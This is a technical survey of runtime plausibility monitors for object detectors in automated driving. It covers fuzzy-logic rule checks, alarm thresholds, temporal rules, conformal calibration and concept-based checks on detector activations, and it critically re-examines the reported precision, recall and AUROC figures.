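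In the first case the detectors clearly disagree. In the second, both scores are borderline, and a small change in either could reverse the reading. Boolean logic gives both cases the maximum alarm, so an engineer who sorts alarms by size cannot tell them apart. Łukasiewicz logic measures the gap between the scores, so its alarm falls to a fifth from the first case to the second. The product alarm falls by almost half, and the Gödel alarm falls least and would still exceed a threshold of 0.5.

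If both scores are calibrated probabilities, the probability of "body part and no person" is at least the Łukasiewicz alarm and at most the Gödel alarm. For the near-tie, it could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.55. The product alarm is the exact probability if the two readings are statistically independent. Body parts and people are far from independent, so the product is not automatically the best estimate.

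### When tiny scores cause large alarms

Residuated implication is the standard choice in the mathematical literature on these logics. It has the attractive property that a rule is fully true whenever b is at least as large as a. Strong implication lacks this property in Gödel and product logic. When both scores are 0.5, it gives the rule a truth value of only 0.5 in Gödel logic and 0.75 in product logic.

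However, residuated implication can give a high alarm when neither concept is present. Suppose a patch of empty road has a body-part score of 0.02 and a person score of 0.005. The residuated product implication is 0.005/0.02 = 0.25, so the alarm is 0.75. The Gödel version gives an even higher alarm of 0.995. Both versions raise an alarm whenever the body-part score is larger than the person score, however small the two are. Strong implication in product logic gives an alarm of 0.02 × 0.995, or about 0.02.

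Most pixels in a street scene show background, so this happens often. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid tried setting all concept scores below 0.005 to zero, but residuated implication still produced many false alarms. A body-part score of 0.02, for example, would not be set to zero. The three researchers used strong implication for their main experiments. In Łukasiewicz logic the two implications are identical, so the problem does not arise.

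Much of the research on fuzzy operators concerns training, where an operator's slope determines how the network changes. Van Krieken and colleagues found that many operators, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for training. A monitor does not train the network, so it can use operators that work poorly for training.

### From pixels to a whole image

The body-part rule gives one truth value per pixel, or 160,000 for a 400 by 400 image. To decide whether the whole image is suspicious, the monitor must evaluate either "the rule holds for all pixels" or "some pixel breaks the rule". One way to evaluate the first is to take the minimum truth value, which is equivalent to taking the maximum alarm for the second. One bad pixel can then determine the result. Taking the mean instead gives every pixel the same small influence.

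*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020), a framework for learning and reasoning with fuzzy rules, uses a generalized mean, which lies between these extremes. The generalized mean raises each value to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid instead averaged the alarms within each window of 33 by 33 pixels, whose side is about the height of a typical head in their data, and took the highest average. The table compares the methods on two invented images in which every other pixel has an alarm of 0.

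| Method | One stray pixel at 0.9 | 800 pixels at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.000006 | 0.0045 |
| Generalized mean, p = 10 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Window average, then maximum | 0.0008 | 0.66 if all fit in one window |

The maximum cannot distinguish a speck of noise from an arm. Both barely change the mean, which would also give a distant pedestrian less weight than a near one because the distant one covers fewer pixels. Window averaging separates the two images best, but the window has a fixed size, so a thin or distant arm fills only a small part of it and gets a low score.

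Applying AND across all the pixels works badly in two fuzzy logics, product and Łukasiewicz. If each of the 160,000 pixels has a truth value of 0.9999, product AND gives about 0.0000001 and Łukasiewicz AND gives exactly 0, so the image would look like a severe violation although no pixel is suspicious. In Gödel logic, AND is the minimum, so the result stays at 0.9999.

The score also depends on which pixels are averaged. If the rule fails completely in a region of 1,000 pixels, the mean truth value over that region is 0. If the monitor instead averages "if the pixel is in the region, the rule holds" over the entire image, the other 159,000 pixels count as true and the mean is 0.994. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid therefore recommend averaging only over the region, and Badreddine and colleagues have a "guarded" quantifier for the same purpose. Whole-image averages can hide failures like this one.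 Both object detectors that Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid tested scored at least 0.975 on the body-part rule in every logic when averaged over whole images.

### Setting the alarm threshold

The last step compares the alarm value with a threshold. Fuzzy logic gives no particular reason to choose 0.5, and window averaging lowers the values of small violations. The usual way to set the threshold is to run the monitor on labelled validation images, measure its errors at many thresholds and choose the one that best fits the monitor's purpose.

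Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid summarized performance at each threshold with the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if precision and recall are both high. The figures below are for image-level alarms under the body-part rule, without the calibration step.

| Detector | Logic | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Boolean | 0.146 | 0.455 |
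| | Łukasiewicz | 0.282 | 0.462 |
| | Product | 0.244 | 0.466 |
| EfficientDet D1 | Boolean | 0.421 | 0.749 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 0.557 | 0.752 |
| | Product | 0.500 | 0.751 |

Moving the threshold had a much larger effect than changing the logic. Fuzzy logic helped considerably at the default threshold of 0.5, but its advantage nearly vanished at the best threshold. Fuzzy logic is therefore most useful when engineers have no labelled data for tuning, or when they expect a tuned threshold to fit new conditions poorly. The right-hand column is optimistic because it uses the threshold that worked best on the test images.

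A high F1 does not guarantee a useful monitor. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid counted 27.7% of the test images as faulty. A monitor that raised an alarm on every image would therefore have a precision of 0.277, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.43, close to the best values for Mask R-CNN. The threshold should depend on what an alarm triggers. If every alarm makes a car brake, engineers need high precision and must accept that the monitor will miss many faults. For EfficientDet D1, one strict setting reached a precision of at least 0.95 with a recall of only about 0.1. If alarms only select images for later review, a low threshold is acceptable.

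### Comparing a model's own hierarchy with an ontology

A rule such as "a car is a vehicle" relies on the model's concepts being related in roughly the same way as the ontology's. If the model groups cars with something else, the rule can raise alarms on many images, and tuning the threshold will not fix that. Engineers can look for such mismatches before deployment by extracting the hierarchy the model has learned.

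Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, built concept trees from three versions of CLIP for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They computed an embedding for each class name and repeatedly merged the most similar classes or groups. They represented each group's parent concept by the average of the group's embeddings and named it with the closest candidate term from ConceptNet, a large network of everyday knowledge. To classify an image, one starts at the top of the tree and moves to the more similar branch at each fork. The tree from the largest model classified 92% of test images correctly, and most of its forks made sense to a human reader. A tree from the smallest model reached only about 46%. Its first fork separated vehicles from other things, and the next tested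 whether the object was "meat".

Keser and colleagues also tested the models against external hierarchies by adding the parent terms to each label, so that "cat" became "animal, pet, cat". The largest model's accuracy fell from 95% to 52% with parent terms from WordNet, a lexical database, and to 54% with terms suggested by GPT-4. Classes with technical parent terms such as "non-mammalian vertebrate" fared worst. They conclude that the model's knowledge does not match these parts of the hierarchies. Long and unusual labels might also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to hierarchy.

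A larger study followed two years later. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, extracted trees from 13 vision-language models on four image collections and compared them with SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. For each group in a tree, they looked up the most specific ontology concept that covers all its members. Each link from a group to a subgroup then receives a score:

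score = min(1, 2/δ), or 0 if the ontology has no downward path

Here δ is the number of steps between the two concepts in the ontology. A link of one or two steps scores 1, and a link of four steps scores 0.5. A group that mixes cats with trucks scores lower because the path from their common ancestor, perhaps "physical object", down to "cat" is long. A tree's consistency is the average score of its links.

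All 13 models scored between 0.86 and 0.89 against SUMO and OpenCyc and between 0.77 and 0.79 against Yago. These scores mean little without the score of a random tree for comparison, because the measure is lenient. If the ontology is itself a tree, the concept for a group always lies at or above the concept for any of its subgroups, so a downward path always exists and even a strange grouping loses points only for long jumps.

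Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues report a trade-off between human-like hierarchies and accuracy. Across 156 experiments, the correlation between accuracy and consistency was −0.46 for SUMO, −0.22 for OpenCyc and −0.30 for Yago. But the experiments pool very different collections, which could by itself produce such a correlation. For example, the bird collection combined very high SUMO consistency with very low accuracy when captions defined the classes. The pattern is absent between models. The most accurate model, a version of SigLIP, also had the highest consistency with SUMO and Yago.

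The difference between images and text matters more for monitoring. Representing each class by the average embedding of its images gave a very different tree from using the average embedding of its captions, even for the same model. On a scale where 0 means identical trees, the average distance between the two ranged from 0.56 to 0.65 depending on the model, compared with about 0.54 for two random trees with 1,000 classes. Text-based trees agreed slightly better with the ontologies, by 0.015 on average. A monitor that defines its concepts by captions may therefore find "is a" relations in the text embeddings that are absent from the image embeddings.

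The extracted trees are also only rough summaries of how the models classify. Following the tree preserved 94% of the accuracy of choosing the most similar class directly when tested on CIFAR-10, but 26% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. An implausible fork in a large tree is a reason to test the model on the classes involved, but the fork may be an artefact of the clustering.

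## Plausibility rules applied to a perception system's outputs

The simplest plausibility monitor takes the list of objects that a detector reports, with their classes, positions and confidences, and checks it against rules. Because it uses only these outputs, engineers can attach it to a network whose internals they cannot access. The reported classes serve as the concepts, so engineers don't need to train a probe.

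### Model assertions

Programmers have long used assertions, short checks in software that raise an error when a value makes no sense. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks. A model assertion is a small function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means no alarm. Kang and colleagues wrote six, none longer than 60 lines of code, and inspected 50 random alarms from each to measure precision.

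| Assertion | Raises an alarm when | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | a vehicle disappears from a video and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | a vehicle appears only very briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | camera and LIDAR (laser scanner) detections do not match | 98% |
| ECG | the predicted heart rhythm changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
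| News | a face that stays in place during a TV scene changes identity, gender or hair colour | 100% |

These figures are high for such simple rules, but 50 alarms is a small sample. Even if 6% of a rule's alarms were false, a sample of 50 would contain no false alarms about one time in twenty.

Some of the errors that the video rules caught had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all boxes, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence detections would have missed them.

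Kang and colleagues did not measure what share of the models' errors the assertions caught. The closest evidence is a test on human labels, in which a commercial labelling service returned 469 vehicle boxes for a street video, 32 of them with the wrong class. An assertion that a tracked object must keep the same label caught 4 of the 32. This assertion cannot catch an object that has the same wrong label in every frame.

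Alarms can also supply training data. When a car's detection flickers, the frames before and after show roughly where the missing box belongs. Kang and colleagues retrained a detector on 1,000 frames with labels corrected this way, 750 of which had triggered the flicker rule. Its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. They did not thoroughly test the rules in real-time systems.

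### 243 rules for driving scenes

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, measured how often networks break a large set of rules. They started from 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Human annotators had given each box in these videos labels from a list of 41, which cover the kind of road user or traffic light, its action and its location. Giunchiglia and colleagues then wrote 243 rules about which labels can go together:

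- 214 rules forbid a pair of labels, such as "red" and "green" for one traffic light.
- Most of the others tie an action to the road users capable of it. For example, anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist.
- Two rules require labels to be present. Every box must contain a road user or traffic light, and everything except a traffic light must have a location.

The final rule set contains only rules that every human-labelled box satisfied. It excludes "Pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians break it. It also excludes the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some incorrect human labels violated it. The set allows about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

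Six video networks then labelled the scenes. Giunchiglia and colleagues counted a label as predicted if its score exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.9. At every threshold, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9 the share reached 99%. Most predictions broke about two rules. All six networks labelled some traffic lights as red and green at once.

At high thresholds, many violations may come from networks that give every label a low score, rather than from contradictions, because a box with no label above the threshold breaks exactly two rules, the ones that require a road user or traffic light and a location. Breaking more rules also did not necessarily mean lower accuracy, since one of the more accurate networks broke more rules than the least accurate one. Flagging nine in ten predictions does little to identify the bad ones, so a monitor built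 on these rules would have to treat contradictions and missing labels separately.

Giunchiglia and colleagues used the rules to repair predictions instead of raising alarms. A solver searched for the nearest permitted set of labels, which took about a millisecond at most. Changing as few labels as possible slightly lowered the accuracy of all six networks. The loss disappeared when the solver prioritized changing labels that the network often gets wrong. A repaired prediction always satisfies the rules, but it can still be wrong. For example, if a light is labeled both red and green, removing "red" satisfies the rule even if the light is red. Adding a penalty for violations during training often improved accuracy but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule.

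### Rules over time

The ROAD-R rules apply to one box at a time, so they cannot express flicker. Temporal logic adds terms such as "previously", "always" and "at some point" to ordinary logic. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a tool that checks temporal rules while a perception system runs. One of their rules is that a confidently detected object far from the edges of the image must also have been present in the previous frame. In slightly simplified symbols, for frame t:

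for all x: conf(x, t) > 0.8 AND inside(x, t) → conf(x, t−1) > 0.7

Here conf(x, t) is the detector's confidence in object x in frame t, or 0 if it did not detect x. The statement inside(x, t) is true if x is far enough from the edges.

Suppose a cyclist in the middle of the picture scores 0.85 in frame 18, is missing in frame 19 and scores 0.9 in frame 20. In frame 20 the "if" part of the rule is true and the "then" part is false, so the monitor raises an alarm. It raises no alarm in frame 19 because there is no cyclist on the list for the rule to apply to.

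The condition about edges prevents alarms for objects that have just entered the picture. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image still breaks the rule, even when the new detection is correct. The rule also relies on a tracker, the program that matches boxes of the same object across successive frames. If the tracker gives the cyclist a new identity, the monitor raises an alarm even though the detector made no mistake.

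Other rules depend on later frames. One in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) requires every object in a frame to exist in the next two frames if those frames fall within one second. A monitor must wait for those frames before it can confirm that the rule holds.

Checking such rules is fast. With ten objects in view, PerceMon took about 0.6 milliseconds per frame, although the time grows exponentially with the number of objects a rule compares at once. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the tool in a driving simulator on scenes such as a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road. They reported only computing times, so their experiment does not show how many detection errors the rules would catch.

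### One calibration for a family of rules

Operators often change their rules after deployment, and a monitor trained for one rule may not work for the next. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that handles a family of temporal rules after one round of training and calibration. Its rules concern the traffic rather than the detector, so a violation means, for example, that the vehicle came too close to someone.

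Each rule starts from a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus the required distance. The rule is satisfied if the margin is zero or more. A rule that must hold throughout the last 16 steps uses the smallest margin in that period, and a rule that must hold at least once uses the largest. AND takes the smaller of two values and OR takes the larger, as in Gödel logic, but the values can be distances in metres instead of numbers between 0 and 1.

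The monitor's network predicts these smallest and largest values directly from images. It predicts both values for seven basic quantities, including speed and clearance in several directions, in each of five time windows. Hoxha and colleagues call the resulting 70 numbers the semantic basis. Minimum and maximum operations then evaluate any AND/OR combination of the 70 without retraining. All 70 are needed, because each is also the value of a rule that an operator might want to check.

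The predictions contain errors, so the monitor subtracts a safety allowance from them. It sets the allowance by conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a bound on future ones:

1. Run the network on 1,000 calibration episodes for which the true values are known, and pick one random moment in each.
2. For each moment, record the largest overestimate among the 70 numbers, after scaling them to make their errors comparable.
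3. Sort the 1,000 results and take the 901st smallest as the allowance for a 90% guarantee.
4. In operation, subtract the allowance, scaled back for each number, from the predictions.

Suppose the predicted margins are 3.0 metres ahead and 1.2 metres to the left, and the allowance is 1.0 metre for both. The lower bounds are then 2.0 and 0.2, so the rule "clear ahead AND clear to the left" has a lower bound of 0.2, the smaller of the two, and the monitor certifies it as satisfied. If the left margin were 0.8, the rule's lower bound would be −0.2 and the monitor would report "uncertain". Lowering the inputs of a minimum or maximum cannot raise the result, so bounds that hold for all 70 numbers also hold for every rule built from them.

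The guarantee is that, at a random moment in a new episode, there is at least a 90% probability that every rule in the family has a true value at or above its lower bound. A stricter version uses the worst moment of each calibration episode and covers all moments of the new episode together. Both versions require the new episode to be exchangeable with the calibration episodes, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of conditions. A new city or unfamiliar weather can invalidate either guarantee.

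The guaranteed 90% is also an average over all moments, most of which are safe. In the test on recorded Waymo driving data, one safety rule held at 96% of moments. The monitor certified 85% of all moments as safe, and 98.5% of these certificates were correct. But it also certified 31.9% of the moments when the rule was broken. Such moments are rare, so a monitor can miss almost a third of them and still meet the guarantee.

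Predicting whole time windows helped most when the windows were long. Hoxha and colleagues compared their semantic-basis monitor, which predicts this way, with one that predicts only the seven current quantities and stores past predictions. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the way ahead was clear almost all the time. For the rule that it had been clear throughout the last 16 steps, the semantic-basis monitor needed an allowance of 0.56 and certified 87% of moments. The other monitor needed 2.25 and certified 60%, because it takes the minimum of many stored predictions, and one bad prediction can make that minimum wrong. Under the stricter guarantee, both certified only about 36%.

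For these comparisons, the monitors recomputed the allowance for each rule from the stored calibration errors, so the 90% applies to that rule alone. An allowance for the whole family would be at least as large. The Waymo test was also easier than real driving in that the network received small bird's-eye views rendered from the dataset and never had to interpret a camera picture of the street.

In their October 2026 research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose writing such properties into a contract for every perception component. The contract would state the conditions under which the component should work and what its outputs should satisfy, including consistency over time and calibration. When those conditions don't hold, the component should report "unknown" instead of a guess.

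### A second model that looks for parts

Rules about boxes and labels cannot tell whether a box marked "person" really contains a person. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, gave that task to a second network, a concept bottleneck model. Such a model first scores a fixed list of concepts and then derives its answer from those scores alone. The check has four steps:

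1. Cut the marked region out of the image and resize it.
2. Turn it into a single-channel edge map with a filter that removes most effects of colour and lighting.
3. Score ten parts, and predict a class from the ten scores. The parts are head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and license plate for cars.
4. Raise an alarm if this class differs from the detector's.

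If the second model rejects a "person", an engineer can use the part scores to see which body parts it failed to find.

On clean test images, the model recognized each part with 90% to 95% accuracy, and the filter made little difference. In artificial fog, however, the filter raised accuracy on people from 35% to 85%, and in snow it raised it from 35% to 65%.

Real detector errors were much harder to find. Keser and colleagues first looked for hallucinated objects, meaning boxes that overlap no labelled object of the reported class. For the detector YOLOv5 on the COCO image collection, the monitor caught 4% of hallucinated people and 12% of hallucinated cars, and at most 35% of its alarms were correct. The researchers inspected more than 50 of the cases it missed and found that most came from missing or inaccurate labels. In many of these cases, the detector had probably found a real person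 whom the annotators had overlooked, so the monitor was right not to raise an alarm. True recall for people is therefore probably higher than 4%, but this test doesn't measure by how much.

A second test used another detector, SqueezeDet, on the KITTI driving images and also counted badly placed boxes as errors. Further training (fine-tuning) on SqueezeDet's own correct and incorrect boxes changed the results completely.

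| Object | Fine-tuned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | no | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Car | yes | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Pedestrian | no | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Pedestrian | yes | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Recall was low before fine-tuning because a box that is shifted to one side still contains wheels and windows, so the second model also classifies it as a car. A box containing only half a car may also be correct, if a tree hides the other half. Fine-tuning improved the results, but it trained the monitor on the typical mistakes of one detector, so the monitor may need retraining when that detector changes.

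A separate model works with any detector without fine-tuning and needs no access to activations. Because it shares no layers with the detector, the two are less likely to fail together. However, developers must find images with labelled parts, train and maintain another network, and run it on every bounding box. The network is small, but Keser and colleagues left tests of its real-time performance to future work. A separate model also provides no information about what the detector computed.

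### Objects missing from every frame

Most of these rules apply only to objects the detector reports. If it never reports the man behind the van, those rules all count as satisfied. The flicker rule applies only if he is detected at least once, and the second model can inspect only boxes the detector has produced. Keser (2023), in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, acknowledges that a checker activated only by the detector's output can find false detections but not missed objects. Missed objects can be the most dangerous errors. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, give the example of a missed object in front of the car, which may lead to a collision.

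Detecting such a miss requires evidence from outside the detector's list. LIDAR can supply it, as in the agreement rule of Kang and colleagues, if the car has the sensor and the laser beam reaches the man. Salvi and colleagues learned rules that predict errors from conditions such as weather and time of day. Those rules can predict when misses are likely, but they can't detect the man behind the van. The detector's middle layers may contain evidence of him, which is why Keser proposes building the plausibility check into the network.

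## Checking an object detector's outputs against its own internal concepts

A detector that misses an object often still responds to it in its middle layers. In *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), when the detector missed a traffic sign, its activation maps usually still contained active regions, some of them at the sign's position. A trained classifier then predicted whether each region contained a missed sign, but its predictions came with no explanation. Schwalbe and colleagues instead used named body parts and a written rule, so an engineer who receives an alarm from their monitor can see, for example, that the middle layers respond to an arm where the output has no person.

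The rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" was tested on two trained detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, which is about a third as large. Eyes represented heads, and arms, wrists, legs and ankles represented limbs. The test images were 2,693 everyday photographs of people from COCO that neither detector had been trained on.

### One image through the monitor

Suppose the man behind the van appears in one of the photographs. The scores below are invented, but the procedure is the study's.

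The monitor pads the photograph to a square, resizes it to 400 by 400 pixels and runs Mask R-CNN on it once. The arm and wrist models take the activations of one layer as input, and the eye, leg and ankle models take those of an earlier layer. Each model outputs a low-resolution mask, which the monitor enlarges to the size of the photograph. These masks are rough, and their overlap with the true masks is at most 0.44.

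At one pixel on the man's sleeve, the arm mask has a value of 0.7, the wrist mask 0.3 and the other masks 0. In product logic, "arm OR wrist" is 0.7 + 0.3 − (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.79, which becomes the truth value of "this pixel shows a body part".

For a pixel inside a person box, the truth value of "this pixel shows a person" is the detector's confidence in that box. Here the detector has produced one box around the man, with a confidence of only 0.1, so the alarm value at the pixel is 0.79 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.71.

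The monitor then averages the alarm values in every window of 33 by 33 pixels and uses the highest average as the score of the whole image. If 600 of the 1,089 pixels in the window around the sleeve have a value of 0.71 and the rest are 0, that window's average is 0.39. If no other window has a higher average, the image's score is also 0.39, so the monitor raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.3 but not at the default of 0.5, even though the sleeve pixels show a clear conflict.

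Engineers can also use the pixel values directly. A car could then ignore an alarm in a part of the image far from its path, or discard only the suspicious part of a prediction.

After the detector's own pass, the check adds only a few simple operations, and Schwalbe and colleagues call the extra computation negligible. Counting a body part as covered when a person is merely close by improved the pixel-level results noticeably, but it took so much memory that they left it out of the main experiments and relied on the window average to remove noise.

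### What counted as a fault

In the study, a pixel counts as missed if it lies inside a box that annotators drew around a person but the detector's person value there is too low. An image counts as faulty if missed pixels fill at least half of any 33 by 33 window.

This definition differs from "the detector missed someone" in three ways. Missing a person whose box covers fewer than 545 pixels does not make an image faulty on its own, and many distant pedestrians are that small. A person whom the detector did find can make an image faulty if the predicted box is much too small. An alarm counts as correct if the image is faulty anywhere, even if the body part that triggered the alarm is somewhere else.

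The window size determines how many images count as faulty. With a single-pixel window, 95% of the images would, because predicted boxes almost never match the annotators' boxes exactly. The share falls to 70% with windows 9 pixels wide, 49% with 17 and 27.7% with 33. Schwalbe and colleagues chose the 33-pixel window, so their image-level results are about large missed patches.

### How well the alarms matched the faults

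For single pixels, the AUROC was about 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.84 to 0.85 for EfficientDet. Many pixels are easy, such as those in a patch of sky, which contains neither a missed person nor a body part. These pixels probably raise the AUROC without making the monitor more useful. Pixel-level recall is low because the monitor has no model for torsos and the corners of a person box contain only background, so most missed pixels cannot trigger an alarm.

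For whole images, the AUROC was 0.62 to 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.67 to 0.70 for EfficientDet, so a random faulty image scored higher than a random sound one in about two out of three pairs. The signal is real but modest, and part of it may be unrelated to the rule. A photograph with a large person in it has more room for both a missed patch and a strong body-part response, so a monitor that used the body-part masks without the detector's output might also have an AUROC above 0.5. The study compares different logics with each other but does not include such a baseline.

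Schwalbe and colleagues also report scores that combine precision P and recall R:

Fβ = (1 + β²)·P·R / (β²·P + R)

F1 treats the two equally, F10 puts nearly all the weight on recall, and F0.1 puts nearly all of it on precision. The highest of these scores are the F10 values of 0.975 and 0.993, which look excellent until one works out what a trivial monitor would achieve. The study does not make this comparison, but it takes only a short calculation. A monitor that raises an alarm on every image has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of faulty images. Its scores are therefore

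F1 = 2p / (1 + p)  and  F10 = 101p / (100p + 1)

and its F0.1 is 1.01p / (0.01p + 1).

| Detector | Score | Alarm on every image | Monitor at its best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, p = 0.277 | F1 | 0.43 | 0.46–0.47 |
| | F10 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| | F0.1 | 0.28 | 0.42–0.49 |
| EfficientDet D1, p ≈ 0.58 | F1 | 0.73 | 0.75–0.76 |
| | F10 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| | F0.1 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The share of faulty images for EfficientDet is an estimate. Schwalbe and colleagues give only one share, 27.7%, and it cannot apply to both detectors. They report a threshold at which EfficientDet's monitor had a recall of at least 0.98 and a precision of at least 0.60. If only 27.7% of its images were faulty, the false positive rate at that threshold would be at most about 26%, and the AUROC would be at least 0.73, but the highest reported value is 0.70. A share of about 58% fits the F10 of 0.993, assuming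 that this score, like Mask R-CNN's, comes from raising an alarm on every image.

So the recall-weighted scores are almost useless for judging the monitor, and F1 is little better. Schwalbe and colleagues describe the threshold with a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.60 as an acceptable balance, but it is hardly better than flagging everything, which would have a precision of about 0.58. They also write that the rule recovered most of EfficientDet's errors, which is true at such a threshold but would be true of any monitor that flags nearly every image.

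The high-precision alarms are better evidence. At one strict threshold for EfficientDet, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, and they covered at least 10% of the faulty images. If 58% of the images were faulty, that means roughly 156 correct alarms and 8 false ones. An engineer who reviewed those images would find a fault in about 95% of them, compared with 58% of images picked at random.

Mask R-CNN had no comparable setting. Its F0.1 scores imply that at any threshold that caught at least a tenth of the faulty images, about half or more of the alarms were false. The rule worked better on EfficientDet, the weaker detector, and the difference in fault rates does not explain this. For EfficientDet, an alarm at the strict threshold multiplied the odds of a fault by about 14, while for Mask R-CNN the factor was below 3.

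Fuzzy logic added little to the ranking of images, raising the image-level AUROC by about 0.01 for Mask R-CNN and 0.02 for EfficientDet. It improved precision-weighted scores only for Mask R-CNN, where the best F0.1 rose from 0.42 to between 0.47 and 0.49, though Schwalbe and colleagues stress this benefit. The gain in F1 was larger with the threshold left at 0.5, where Łukasiewicz logic nearly doubled Mask R-CNN's score.

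### The rule in reverse

To find person boxes that contain no person, the monitor uses the reverse rule, "a person has a body part", and checks whether the body-part models respond anywhere inside each predicted box. Schwalbe and colleagues counted a box as false if its confidence was above 0.5 and the annotators' person boxes covered less than 20% of it. By this definition, 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's predictions and 0.03% of EfficientDet's were false.

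The AUROC was much higher than for the first rule, at 0.93 for Mask R-CNN. For EfficientDet it was 0.99 in Boolean and product logic and 0.89 in Łukasiewicz logic. If the test included boxes with low confidence, some of this improvement may come from the detector's own confidence scores, because such a box cannot count as false and automatically gets a low alarm value.

Most alarms were wrong despite the high AUROC, because the detectors' errors were so rare. The best F1 was 0.25 for Mask R-CNN and 0.12 for EfficientDet. The F0.1 scores imply that, at any threshold that caught at least a tenth of the false boxes, at most about 17% of the alarms were correct for Mask R-CNN and 12% for EfficientDet, which is too low for a car to brake or discard a detection based on an alarm.

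For this rule, however, the recall-weighted scores are informative. On Mask R-CNN, the monitor reached an F10 of about 0.85, while flagging every box would give 0.62. The monitor did badly on very small boxes, partly because the window has a fixed size, and better on larger ones. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest using it to select boxes for people to inspect, where false alarms would only waste time.

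### Comparing detectors and finding weak spots

Averaging the first rule's truth value over all pixels and images also gives each detector a consistency score. Mask R-CNN scored 0.991 to 0.994 and EfficientDet 0.975 to 0.988, depending on the logic and calibration. The scores are close to 1 because most pixels show background. Measured by distance from 1, EfficientDet broke the rule two to three times as much as Mask R-CNN, and it scored lower in every version of the rule that Schwalbe and colleagues tried.

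They conclude that EfficientDet has some simple logical gaps and might improve if engineers trained it further for consistency or corrected its output with the monitor. But the score doesn't distinguish these gaps from poor concept masks. EfficientDet's body-part masks were less accurate than Mask R-CNN's for all five parts, and a mask that extends past the edge of a person breaks the rule even when the detector is right. Yet a detector whose layers contained no trace of body parts would get a nearly perfect score.

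Schwalbe and colleagues then looked at the images with the lowest consistency, leaving out background pixels that would dilute the average. They found several patterns:

- When an object in front of a person divided the visible body into separate pieces, Mask R-CNN sometimes drew a box that was too small.
- Mask R-CNN also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets.
- EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, for example by an object or the edge of the photograph.

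Engineers can act on findings like these, for example by adding training images in which objects partly hide people. But the patterns vary between detectors. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined specialised pedestrian detectors and found that hiding lower-body joints made the largest difference to detection, 21.1% on average, compared with 12.2% for the upper body and 4.7% for the head. A typical case is a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle, with only the head and upper body in view. The eye, arm and wrist models would then have to supply most of the evidence that a person is there.

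Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. Their results depend on the concept models and the rule, and a broken rule does not necessarily mean that the detector made an error. They also describe their conversion of boxes into masks and their definition of a fault as simple first attempts. A box marks everything inside it as "person", including the background in its corners, so a body-part response there breaks no rule.

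### Tests since 2022

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the monitoring test with other detectors, rules or image collections. The 2023 check by Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues uses a separate network instead of reading the detector's own layers. A thesis topic at the University of Lübeck, which describes the 2022 demonstration as a very small setup, proposes a comparison across convolutional networks and transformers, general and automotive images, and several types of rule. It would measure false alarms against the errors uncovered. Schwalbe leads the university's *Junior Research Group Correctable Hybrid Artificial Intelligence (chAI)*, which is still working on how to verify and correct knowledge such as "a head belongs to a person" inside networks.

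The closest later result comes from a monitor that uses no concepts or rules. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a network to predict whether the detector YOLOv8 had missed anyone in an image. The network compares YOLOv8's internal activations with the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats a mismatch as a sign of failure. They trained it on about 58,000 COCO images, labelled by whether YOLOv8 had found every person.

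On 2,693 COCO test images, this monitor reached an AUROC of 0.929. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the images, and 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted when its threshold was set to reject 5% of the sound images. On unfamiliar images, such as cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather, the average AUROC fell to 0.803.

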